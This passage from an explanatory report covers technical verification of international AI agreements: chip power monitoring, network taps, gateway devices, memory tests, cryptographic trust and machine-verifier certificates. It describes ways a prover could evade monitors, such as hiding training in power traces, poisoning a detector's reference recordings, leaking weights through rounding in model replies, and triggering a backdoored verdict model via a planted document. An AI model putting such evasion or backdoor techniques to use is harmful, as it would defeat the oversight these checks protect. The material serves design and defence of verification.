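That bound is deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes that every uncertainty favours the prover at once. But in actual runs with matching energy totals, Kimpson and colleagues hid work that used up to 41 per cent of the chip's capacity. If the same share could be hidden at the 10,000-chip site, the meter would leave a far larger gap than the 8 per cent left by the proofs.

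The bound falls to 0.34 if the inspector re-runs the declared work on their own hardware and knows the chips' clock speed, but nobody yet has a deployable way to read that speed. Without it, the bound stays near 1. The bound falls to 0.059 if the inspector also assumes that the hidden work resembles the AI computations the researchers measured, and knows the chip's idle power more precisely. All these figures are for single chips of one type, and there is no formula yet for a whole site.

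Sensors are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) trained a classifier that distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for kinds of model it had not been trained on. When the work was disguised in one particular way, the detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, until they added a second test.

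*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learns only what declared work looks like and flags anything else, so it does not need to anticipate disguises. Kimpson clamped a probe to the supply cable of one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, answered prompts or trained a small language model. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples of training, including training disguised in five ways. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

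The method depends on the recordings of declared work that the monitor learns from. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor raised an alarm during nearly all of the chip's idle time, so an inspector would notice the mistake. But when training made up about 5 per cent of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed the best-hidden training entirely and raised no alarms that would reveal the fault. Kimpson compares this to authenticating a reference warhead. The inspector would have to watch the recordings being made and later test the monitor with known training that resembles the declared work as closely as a cheater's training would.

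An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Ordinary scientific computing set it off almost continuously, so inspectors would need a procedure for checking whether an alarm had an innocent cause. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) extends the approach from single chips to a whole data centre, but so far it uses a model of the centre's power draw rather than measurements from a real centre.

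### MIRI's design: record everything, check a sample

A network tap records data travelling between machines. On an optical fibre, it can be as simple as a splitter, two strands of glass fused together so that part of the light goes down each strand. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep records for regulators, and the Frankfurt exchange has installed 60 devices for this purpose.

Taps are central to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper by Naci Cankaya of MIRI. The system would work as follows:

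1. Taps on every external cable of a group of AI servers hash all the traffic, without interpreting it.
2. The hashes go to the inspector. A splitter gives the prover the same signal, so it can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else has left.
3. The prover stores the traffic itself, with a list of what it says each stretch contains.
4. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random, and the prover sends the matching traffic to a sealed room inside its own data centre.
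5. At least three computers in the room check the traffic against the hashes and re-run the declared computation. The prover trusts one of them, the inspector another and a third party the last.
6. If the computers agree, the room releases a minimal answer, such as the hashes that passed.

The taps commit to all the traffic that passes through them, so the prover no longer chooses what to commit to. The inspector can therefore sample from all the traffic, and traffic that the declared work can't explain is a sign of undeclared work.

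Recording evidence separately from evaluating it allows the taps to be simple circuits that nobody can reprogram, while the complicated software runs only in the sealed room. The inspector can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheater would have to evade detection methods developed after the records were made.

The system needs no chip that both sides trust. Cankaya avoids relying on one partly because of the long struggle to build warhead information barriers that both sides could trust. The two sides jointly inspect only the splitters, one-way links and enclosures, which contain no logic. Each side's computer in the sealed room can use fast AI chips that that side doesn't trust. A simple trusted device gives the chip the inputs, withholds the prover's claimed answer so the chip can't copy it, and compares the results itself.

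If the three computers disagree, no verdict leaves the room. A dishonest inspector could cause disagreements on purpose and leak one bit of information each time, so the two sides would have to agree on a limit to the number of disagreements. As with proofs of training, they would also need a way to tell cheating from a fault.

If zero-knowledge proofs later replaced re-execution, as Cankaya allows, none of the inspector's computers would handle the prover's data. At zkLLM's speed for a model with 13 billion weights, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day from a fleet of 200,000 GPUs. If all of them passed, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.028 per cent of the fleet's requests broke the rules. However, the proofs would have to reproduce the chips' exact rounding to match the recorded traffic, and how to do that is still an open problem. The inspector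 would also still need the taps, because proofs would replace only the sealed room.

Taps at the edge of a cluster can't stop a secret computation inside it, but they make it hard to get the results out. Data could still leave by other routes, such as radio signals or fluctuations on the power line. The system overview proposes holding these below a few kilobits per second, because blocking them completely is unrealistic. At one kilobit per second, exporting a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 170 years, but a 1,000-word answer would take less than a minute. The design is therefore much better at stopping a state from exporting a secretly trained model than at stopping it from asking a forbidden model a few important questions. Guards would also have to stop anyone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

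### The Secure Gateway Device

Hashing traffic commits the prover to its content, but the prover could still hide messages in the timing of the data or in the labels that networks attach to it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed the Secure Gateway Device to remove these channels. Everything entering or leaving the cluster would pass through it.

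Data travels in packets whose headers contain some freely chosen numbers, which the device overwrites with random ones. The prover and the inspector generate the random numbers together, much as they could generate a training seed, because either one could use the numbers to send messages if it controlled them. The device then holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information in their timing.

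The device also hashes the packets' contents and sends the hashes to the inspector. Before the hashes leave, a machine belonging to the prover retransmits them at regular intervals, in case the inspector's equipment has hidden a signal in their timing. Splitters let each side check the other's part. As in MIRI's system, neither side has to trust the other's processors.

The hashes could still reveal the replies. Chatbots often send replies one token at a time, and a model might have only 200,000 possible tokens, so an inspector could hash every token in advance and look up each hash. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending about ten tokens at a time or hashing many packets together.

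The largest remaining leak is in the model's replies. If re-execution tolerates small rounding differences, a prover can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to export a terabyte of weights in under three days. Faked hardware failures could leak only about one kilobit a day. Exact re-execution would close the leak through replies, so reproducible arithmetic helps show that nothing was left undeclared, as well as helping to check individual answers.

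Storage would be affordable. For 100,000 GPUs, even a very wasteful scheme would require the prover to store 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, on drives costing about €22.5 million. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

Nobody has built the device. A Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, whereas a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits, more than 2,500 times as much. Engineers have built the main components separately, including equipment that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Their design assumes that guards and shielding have closed every other route out of the building, and closing those routes may be the harder problem.

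### Filling the memory

A chip can't run a large model without memory to hold the weights. An inspector can therefore check that a chip is idle by filling its memory with random data, which the prover can't compress, and then asking for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the prover has kept 5 per cent of the memory for something else, 90 requests would give the inspector a 99 per cent chance of detecting it.

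The prover might fetch the missing data from another machine, so the inspector also times the answers. Reading a server's own memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. The inspector has to trust the clock and know how much memory the machine really has. The prover reveals very little, because the test data are random.

Filling the main memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. This also erases whatever was there before, so the same procedure could wipe a cluster between declared jobs. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a related test for chips in use. The GPU receives challenges at random times and must answer them from data stored in its own memory.

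These methods are at an early stage. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has run initial experiments on wiping memory, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing test over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. A test also shows only what the memory held at the time. For the unused chips among the 8 per cent, cutting the power may be simpler. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which inspectors keep checking that such hardware is off.

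### Sites that nobody declared

Taps, meters and memory tests work only at sites the inspector knows about. Finding the others starts with an inventory of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell an inspector where it is, and the large sites that Epoch AI has identified hold only 15 per cent of the chips.

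An undeclared site with 10,000 chips would hold 0.05 per cent of the world total. Ruling out such a site by counting would require an inventory with a margin of error smaller than the site itself, and no available inventory is nearly that accurate.

New chips are easier to track because TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors and only three firms make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and later confirm that it had arrived at a declared site. This would stop the number of unaccounted-for chips from growing, but it wouldn't find those already sold.

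Satellites can find large sites, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. They reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. The undeclared site in the example is therefore at the limit of what they can find, and a state could split it into ten sites of 1,000 chips each. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) explores finding undeclared computing by monitoring power on the electricity grid instead. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as violations require less computation, finding hidden chips will become infeasible before monitoring declared ones does.

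For small sites, the best evidence may come from the people who buy the chips, install the cooling and run the training, any of whom might talk to an inspector or a foreign intelligence service. But a smaller site needs fewer people, and a government can choose them for their loyalty.

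## What the cryptography and its code must be trusted for

An inspector who has found every site and agreed on the wording of every rule must still decide whether to believe a proof that passes verification. Believing it means trusting that certain mathematical problems are hard, that nobody rigged the public constants, that the security theorems apply to the systems people actually run, and that the programmers made no mistakes. The best-studied hard problems have held up well so far, and most of the known failures are in the code.

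### Hard problems and quantum computers

A SNARK built only from hash functions assumes that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash and that hashes are unpredictable enough to replace the inspector's random challenges.

Systems built on elliptic curves rely instead on the discrete logarithm problem being hard. For example, 2 to the power 10 is 14 modulo 101. Computing 14 from the exponent 10 is easy, but recovering the exponent from 14 takes a search. On an elliptic curve of the usual size, the best known search takes an ordinary computer about 2¹²⁸ steps. These systems are attractive because their proofs can be as short as a few hundred bytes.

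A large quantum computer would solve the discrete logarithm problem quickly, which would let its owner forge elliptic-curve proofs. Hash functions should remain secure, because the best known quantum search still takes about the square root of the usual number of steps, and designers can compensate with longer hashes. Cook (2026) adds in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* that hash functions such as SHA-256 have "a high ratio of muddle to mathematics", which leaves an attacker little structure to exploit. FlashProve uses hash functions, and according to Razzaq, Anthropic says this makes it secure against quantum computers.

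A proof accepted today would stay convincing even if quantum computers arrived later, but commitments are more exposed because they remain in use for years. Suppose a company makes an elliptic-curve commitment to its tested model in 2027 and is still serving that model in 2037. If it gets a powerful enough quantum computer in 2035, it could open the old commitment to a different set of weights. This is a strong reason to prefer hash-based commitments for a long-lasting agreement.

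### What AI has broken so far

AI systems began finding new attacks on serious cryptography in 2026. In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. The model found a symmetry in the scheme's underlying lattice that nobody had exploited, which took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Breaking the smallest version of HAWK now takes about 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴, or 67 million times fewer.

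The cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson puts the security level of a larger version, HAWK-512, at 108 bits or less, down from 128 (at n bits, an attack takes about 2ⁿ steps). In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), he considers this a meaningful break but not a practical attack. HAWK's designers have since withdrawn it from the US process, according to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026).

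The other attacks in Anthropic's report are on ciphers and hash functions:

| Target | Result | Still standing |
|---|---|---|
| AES, the most widely used cipher | Attack on 7 of its 10 rounds, 200 to 800 times faster than before | Full cipher; even the weakened version needs an impossible 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages |
| LEA, a cipher for small devices | 13 of its 24 rounds broken in under an hour on a desktop computer | Full cipher |
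| Poseidon and SHA-1, hash functions | Known attacks improved less than tenfold | The new gains are small |

Poseidon matters most here because it is designed for proof systems, where it needs far fewer equations than an ordinary hash function. A tenfold improvement in an attack would remove only about 3.3 bits from a 128-bit safety margin. But the results for LEA and HAWK suggest that little-studied designs are most at risk, and Poseidon is much newer than SHA-256. A cautious inspector might insist on SHA-256, even though the prover would have to do more computation.

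*AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, August 2026) describes using AI agents to find eight published cryptographic constructions that failed at their stated settings or did not meet their claims. One was a commitment scheme that its owner could open to any message, which would make it useless for committing to a model's weights. In all eight cases, the underlying mathematical problem was still hard to solve, but the designers had built on it incorrectly.

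Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether they have found anything worse. Birch notes that OpenAI's list of 376 papers of AI-generated mathematics included no cryptography, and Cook reports speculation that the companies are holding back dangerous results. Cook doubts this, because proving a conjecture that everyone already believes doesn't break any cryptography, and an attack requires a new idea. That is only mildly reassuring, since the HAWK attack was a new idea. Governments also have good reason to keep such discoveries secret, and under an AI agreement the prover may be a government.

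As a precaution, the verifier could demand two proofs of each claim, from systems that rely on different hard problems. A forger would then have to break both systems. But the prover would take a greater risk, because a weakness in either system could reveal the prover's secrets.

### Constants that somebody had to choose

The elliptic-curve systems with the shortest proofs usually need a trusted setup. Someone picks a secret number, publishes disguised values calculated from it, and must then destroy the number.

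The line 5 + 10X from the sumcheck example shows why. Suppose the secret number is 7. The prover commits to the line by publishing a disguised version of its value at 7, which is 75. To prove that the line's value at 3 is 35, the prover divides 5 + 10X − 35 by X − 3 and gets exactly 10. The inspector then checks, using only disguised values, that

10 × (7 − 3) = 75 − 35

If the prover claims 39 instead, the division leaves a remainder, and the prover can't continue without the secret number. A prover who knows the secret is 7 can calculate (75 − 39)/(7 − 3) = 9. The false claim then passes the inspector's check, because 9 × 4 = 36 and 75 − 39 = 36. Anyone who keeps the secret can therefore forge a proof of any claim that looks exactly like an honest proof.

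Developers reduce this risk with a ceremony. Each participant in turn multiplies the secret by a random number and then destroys that number. A cheat would need every participant's number, so the setup is safe if even one participant is honest. Ethereum's ceremony in 2023 collected more than 140,000 contributions. An agreement between two governments needs only two contributions, one from each, because each government can trust its own. Other countries would have to trust that the two had not colluded.

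But even if every participant in a ceremony is honest, a mistake in the instructions can make the proofs insecure. In 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind the cryptocurrency Zcash, discovered that the Zcash ceremony had produced extra values that would have let people create counterfeit coins. The error came from a published paper that the instructions were based on. The company fixed the flaw and found no evidence that anyone had used it, but most such evidence would have been hidden because the proofs conceal the details of every payment.

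Hash-based systems need no secret number, but they still contain constants that somebody chose. The best-known dispute over such constants concerned the elliptic curves that the US standards body, NIST, published in 2000. NIST's procedure hashed a number called a seed and derived the curve from the result, so that nobody could pick a curve directly. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

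An agency that knew of a secret weakness in some curves could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. The suspicion had some basis, because the NSA put a backdoor in another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook (2026) recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. In 2017 Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how the NSA might have rigged a curve if it could choose among 2⁷⁰ seeds.

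In October 2026, Anthropic's researchers and its Claude model established that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time on the computer's clock. For P-256, one of the standard curves, that time was 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997. Valsorda wrote an independent program that produced the same seeds (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026).

Even if the NSA could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, it would have had about a billion (2³⁰) choices. That is far too few for the method Bernstein and Lange described. However, the generator also produced about as many suitable seeds that NIST never published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the omissions.

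Most specialists already trusted the curves, and proof systems generally use different ones. Still, it took 26 years to clear up a doubt that a record of the procedure would have prevented. The parties to an AI agreement could generate their constants together, as they might generate a training seed, and publish how they did it.

### A theorem about an ideal hash

Most short proofs rely on the Fiat–Shamir method, in which the prover hashes its own messages to get the random challenges. Cryptographers have proved the method secure for an ideal hash function, which gives a random answer to every new input, but real hash functions are short public programs. Matthew Green's blog post *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) warns that ideal models can give people confidence in schemes that are totally insecure in practice.

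For decades, the known examples were protocols that researchers had designed to fail. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, found a failure in GKR, a standard protocol that developers had used in practice. GKR applies sumcheck to a calculation layer by layer. Whatever hash function the designers choose, there is a version of the protocol in which a cheat can make the verifier accept a proof of a false claim.

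The attack works because a real hash function is a calculation, so a circuit (the set of equations or operations to be proved) can contain a copy of it. The circuit's author can then design the circuit to interact badly with the challenges. No circuit could contain an ideal hash function, because a table of random answers to every possible input would be far too large.

Khovratovich and colleagues also show that, for any circuit and any desired answer, a cheat can write another circuit that computes the same thing but allows a valid proof of that answer. An inspector who confirmed that the two circuits always give the same results would miss this weakness. Security therefore depends on how the program is written as well as on what it computes.

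In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier calls the result exciting in theory but highly contrived, and doubts that it will lead to practical attacks. That seems right when an honest party writes the program. An AI agreement could be an exception, because in the design for proofs of training described earlier, the trainer writes the specification and the inspector sees only its hash. The published attack applies to a different kind of proof system, but hiding the program from the inspector removes an obvious defence.

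Designers can limit a circuit's depth so that it cannot compute the hash function. In 2025, Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed a stronger remedy, a variant of Fiat–Shamir that adds a small computational puzzle to make this kind of attack harder. A complete solution may be out of reach. The earlier paper *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm, Revisited* shows that, for many well-studied protocols, the usual kind of security proof cannot establish that Fiat–Shamir is sound from any standard assumption. For the most important claims, an inspector could avoid the problem by sending random challenges in person, though the proof would then convince only that inspector.

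### The conjecture behind shorter proofs

Hash-based systems had a different theoretical problem in November 2025. To avoid reading the whole trace, the checker relies on an error-correcting code, which spreads each piece of data over a longer list. For example, the numbers 5 and 15 are the values of the line 5 + 10X at X = 0 and X = 1. The prover extends them to the eight values 5, 15, 25, 35, 45, 55, 65 and 75. If the prover changes the 15 to 16, the line becomes 5 + 11X, and seven of the eight values change, so a checker that looks at one random position is likely to notice.

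A cheat might commit to a list that follows no single line, so the checker must also test whether the list is close to a valid one. To save work, it tests a random mixture of many lists instead of testing each one. The system's security depends on how reliably a bad list makes the mixture bad too.

With fourfold redundancy, as in the example, mathematicians had proved that each position the checker opens cuts a cheat's chance of success to about a half. Many designers assumed that each one cut it to about a quarter. This was roughly what the proximity-gap conjecture implied, and it made proofs much shorter. Opening 50 positions then gives

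- a security level of 100 bits if the conjecture is true, because (1/4)⁵⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰
- a proven level of only 50 bits, because (1/2)⁵⁰ = 2⁻⁵⁰.

Three papers disproved the conjecture within a week. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) refuted several versions of it that underlie widely used proof systems. Four of the five people who had proposed one of those versions co-wrote *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025).

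The practical damage was small. The papers show that the most aggressive settings are unsafe, but leave a large range that nobody has proved either safe or unsafe. According to *Proximity Gaps* (Mohnblatt, 2025), a system that moves to the nearest setting still thought to be safe needs proofs at most 2 to 3 per cent larger. By the same estimate, a system that claimed 100 bits of security and changed nothing would lose about two or three bits. Moving to proven settings doubles the size of the proofs and the time to check them, but hardly affects the prover.

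For an AI agreement, the proven settings are clearly worth using, since proving takes far more computation than checking. Better mathematics may eventually remove the penalty for using them. There is a $1 million prize for progress on the problem, according to the podcast site zeroknowledge.fm, and *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) proves that a related family of codes has the property designers wanted.

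### Equations that somebody forgot

Programming mistakes have done more harm than any of these theoretical gaps. *What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos et al., 2024) collected 141 vulnerabilities in real SNARK systems, 99 of them in circuits. About 96 per cent of those 99 were cases of under-constrained circuits, in which the developers had left out an equation the circuit needed.

Suppose a company has to prove that two training runs, a and b, used no more than 50 units of computation in total. A circuit working modulo 101 might have three lines:

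1. total = a + b
2. total + spare = 50
3. spare is a whole number from 0 to 50

If each run used 30 units, the total is 60 and the company has broken the cap. But if the developer forgets the third line, the company can enter 91 as the spare amount, and the checker accepts because 60 + 91 = 151, which is 50 modulo 101. With the third line in place, no permitted value of "spare" makes the checker accept.

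Even the complete version would accept a company whose runs used 75 and 76 units. Their total, 151, is again 50 modulo 101, so the company can enter a spare amount of zero. To prevent this, the circuit needs further equations that keep a and b at 50 or below.

Ordinary testing rarely finds such mistakes, because an honest prover fills in the correct values and every honest proof passes. To find them, the tester has to look for false values that the equations allow. An inspector would see nothing wrong with a proof built on such values, because it is valid by the checker's rules.

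The code around the circuit can fail too. In 2022 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed vulnerabilities that it named Frozen Heart. The developers of several proof systems had implemented Fiat–Shamir insecurely, so malicious users could forge proofs, according to a post reproduced on malware.news. In 2025 the developers of the Solana blockchain fixed a similar flaw that could have let an attacker create unlimited amounts of certain tokens. Mohnblatt's company, ZK Security, has also found vulnerabilities in the proof systems Aleo and Halo2.

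Cryptocurrency companies have a strong incentive to find such bugs, because a thief could use one to steal from them immediately. A state that found one in a treaty's checker would probably keep it secret so that it could cheat later.

### Proving that the checker is correct

Formal verification can rule out many of these mistakes. People use a language such as Lean to write a mathematical proof about a program, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. For a circuit, the proof is meant to show that the equations don't let the prover cheat. Nethermind, an engineering company, has done this for the part of the SP1 zkVM that adds and subtracts.

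Pogorelec describes two checkers that come with FlashProve. One is a fast C++ program for everyday use. The other is a slow reference version in Lean, with a computer-checked proof that it accepts only claims covered by the soundness theorem. Both gave the same result on every test proof.

This is much stronger evidence than most proof systems offer, but FlashProve's developers do not promise that the scientific paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code match. Somebody has to compare the three by hand, and the developers supply an interactive viewer for this. Agreement on test proofs is also weak evidence that no forged proof could exploit a bug in the C++ program. An inspector could address this by also running the slow checker, at least on the most important proofs.

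No part of the program that generates the proofs has been formally verified. A bug in it can't make a correct checker accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights. So the verified checker mostly benefits the inspector, while the company still has to rely on an ordinary audit to protect its secrets.

Formal proofs used to take too long for most projects. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* (Dalal) describes how Succinct, the company behind SP1, used Anthropic's models to verify VEIL, a method for adding zero knowledge to hash-based proofs. VEIL depends on about thirty pages of new arguments that nobody had peer-reviewed. Formalising such a paper commonly takes people ten times as long as writing it, but with Claude it took one to two times as long.

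The work exposed an error in the paper that the developers hadn't noticed. They had called one protocol perfectly zero-knowledge, but it was only statistically so, and only against an inspector who follows the rules. The error made no practical difference to VEIL.

Claude wrote the proofs largely on its own. That required little trust in Claude, because Lean rejects an incorrect proof whoever wrote it. The definitions and theorem statements were much harder, because Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. People had to read them, which for a full protocol can mean reading a thousand lines.

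Dalal reports two kinds of mistake that were easy to overlook. Claude sometimes swapped the order of "for every" and "there is", which is like confusing "every lock has a key" with "one key opens every lock". The definition of zero knowledge depends on this order, since it requires a simulator for every inspector. Claude also defined dishonest provers that stored less of the conversation than real ones would. A soundness theorem about such provers could be correct and still not cover the attacks that matter. Dalal advises writing the definitions by hand and using AI only for the proofs.

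In November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google applied formal verification on a much larger scale. In *AlphaProof Code*, they used AI agents to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean proofs, but people have to trust only about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. The proofs cover the machine code that the processor runs, so they don't depend on the compiler, which translates source code into machine code.

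The same approach could connect FlashProve's fast checker to its soundness theorem. A checker for an AI agreement suits this approach because it does one fixed job and both governments would want to examine it anyway.

### What is left to trust

Even a checker with a complete formal proof depends on a few things outside that proof:

- The theorem statements, including the definitions they use. They also contain the cryptographic assumptions, since Lean can prove that a system is secure if its hash function is, but not that the hash function is secure.
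- Lean's logic and its kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends treating AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as possible attempts to mislead. For such cases it describes a stricter tool, which builds the proof in isolation and compares the theorem with a trusted copy. That tool still relies on a single kernel, and a bug in the kernel could let a false theorem through.
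- The compiler, unless the proof covers the machine code. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed that a compiler can insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code. Some Lean proofs also run compiled code as a shortcut, which makes the compiler part of the evidence for the theorem itself.
- The machine that runs the checker, which somebody could have tampered with, and its processor, which could have a fault.

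Each government can deal with the last three independently. The checker is public and runs on an ordinary computer, so the United States and China could each compile it with their own tools and run it on their own machines. They could also write separate kernels to recheck the theorems. A backdoor on one side would then affect only that side's verdict, and a disagreement between the two verdicts would show that something was wrong.

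Duplication doesn't help with the theorem statements, because both governments would be checking the same text. If a definition leaves out a way to cheat, every kernel and computer will still accept the theorem. Experts from both sides have to read the statements and definitions themselves, so it makes sense to keep them short.

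## Checking a machine verifier's verdicts

An AI system that judged whether a state was keeping an agreement would be far too large for people to verify, but the inspector might not need to trust it. If each verdict came with a certificate, a piece of data that a small checker can test, the inspector would only have to trust the checker, which people can verify. The AI system would do the difficult part, finding the certificate, and it wouldn't matter whether somebody had trained it to favour one side.

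Engineers already separate finding a proof from checking it. Automated reasoning tools search for proofs that a program or a security policy has some property. These tools can have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, which developers keep changing to make the tools faster. A program that checks their proofs may need only a few thousand lines and rarely changes. In 2021 Amazon Web Services used automated reasoning tools in an audit against the payment card industry's security standard, and the outside auditor agreed to accept the output of tools that produce auditable proofs.

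### Three premises

The argument works only if the verdict has a certificate, the checker is correct, and the evidence is genuine. Formal verification can make the checker very reliable, as long as people read the theorem statements carefully.

A company that supplies false records can get a valid certificate for a false verdict, so inspectors would still need network taps and other physical checks to help check that the records are genuine. MIRI suggests they also visit data centres to count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras.

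Some evidence may come from sources that a government won't share. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) expect that some monitoring of AI computing, such as measuring power use and tracking chips, will remain a national capability, like spy satellites. A government could prove in zero knowledge that a verdict follows from its intelligence, but the accused state would have no reason to believe the intelligence was real.

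A machine verifier could also withhold a certificate from a prover that was keeping the rules. The prover could then use another system, because the checker accepts any valid certificate, whatever produced it. The prover could even run the machine verifier in its own data centre and send out only a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid certificate, so that no foreign system would need to have access to its secrets.

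Whether a certificate exists at all depends on the kind of verdict:

| Kind of verdict | Example | What a certificate can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Total training compute was under the cap | The verdict itself, if the records are genuine and complete |
| An agreed model's answer | The agreed model read these files and answered "compliant" | That this model gave this answer to these files |
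| Judgement | This research programme is dangerous | No certificate is known |

### Sums and agreed models

Suppose a company has committed to the totals of three training runs: 4.1 × 10²⁴, 3.2 × 10²⁴ and 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The company can prove that their sum, 9.2 × 10²⁴, is below a cap of 10²⁵ without revealing any of these figures, and nobody has to trust the system that produced the proof.

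An AI system could still help with arithmetic verdicts, because the records may be hard to organise. Showing that declared jobs account for all the traffic on a network requires matching millions of stretches of traffic to those jobs. Finding a complete match may take a clever search, but checking it only requires confirming that each stretch fits its job and that none is left unexplained.

Other verdicts require a system that can read and interpret documents. Two governments could choose a model together, commit to its weights, and use a proof of inference to show that it produced a verdict from committed evidence. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for customers of cloud services. A publisher registers a model's weights with a trusted registrar, and the customer can then check that the provider ran the main part of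 that model. The system does not guarantee that the registration was correct or provide assurance of "semantic model quality". Two governments could solve the registration problem by each computing the commitment themselves, but they would still not know whether the model's answers were good.

The proof rules out tampering by the model's operator only if the operator has no choices left to make. Suppose the agreed model would still answer "compliant" for 5 per cent of random seeds when given damning evidence. An operator who tried 100 seeds would have a 99.4 per cent chance of getting that answer at least once, and the proof for that run would be valid. The two sides would therefore have to fix the seed, the instructions and the order of the documents in advance.

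Even then, the proof would not show that the model judged well or had acceptable aims. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) describes proofs of inference and of training as establishing properties other than correctness. According to Scher's draft treaty, nobody can say with certainty why an AI system made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. The inspected state would also write many of the documents the model reads. If that state had planted a backdoor in the model, it could put the trigger in one of those documents and get a valid proof of the verdict it wanted.

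The 2025 paper *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* openly relies on this kind of trust. It proposes using a capable model as a trusted third party for problems that cryptography can't yet handle. The model would receive both sides' secrets, keep no memory of them and release only a restricted output. The proposal assumes that everyone involved trusts the model, but two rival governments would dispute whether it is trustworthy.

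*Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, from the new British research centre CCTI, sets out a plan for AI agents to prove their claims and reasoning to one another without trusted third parties. The plan has £2.4 million in funding from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Existing methods could prove which model wrote a piece of reasoning, but they could prove that the reasoning is valid only if somebody had first translated it into a formal language.

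### A weak checker and a strong prover

The certificates described so far are files for an inspector to read, but an inspector who can also ask questions can verify much more. In *IP = PSPACE* (1992), Adi Shamir proved that a checker with random numbers, a prover to question and a reasonable amount of time can verify exactly the claims that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory. "Reasonable" here means growing no faster than a fixed power of the claim's length. Such a computer may run for an exponentially long time by reusing its memory, so the checker can verify answers that it could never work out for itself.

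This was a surprise, because earlier results had suggested that interaction might add little to ordinary written proofs. According to Boston University's *Lecture Notes 22*, the breakthrough took a month, from Noam Nisan's result for several provers on 27 November 1989 to Shamir's theorem on 26 December.

The proof turns logic into arithmetic. Take the claim "for every x there is a y that differs from x", where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The expression x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y equals 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. "There is" becomes a sum over the values of y, and "for every" becomes a product over the values of x:

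(0 + 1) × (1 + 0) = 1

Any nonzero result means the claim is true. Reversing the order gives "there is a y that differs from every x", which becomes (0 × 1) + (1 × 0) = 0, so that claim is false. A longer question of the same form is whether a player can force a win within a set number of moves: there is a move such that, for every reply, there is another move, and so on.

A version of sumcheck that handles products as well as sums can then verify the result. Multiplying polynomials repeatedly would produce very high powers, but the protocol can keep replacing x² with x because the two are equal when x is 0 or 1.

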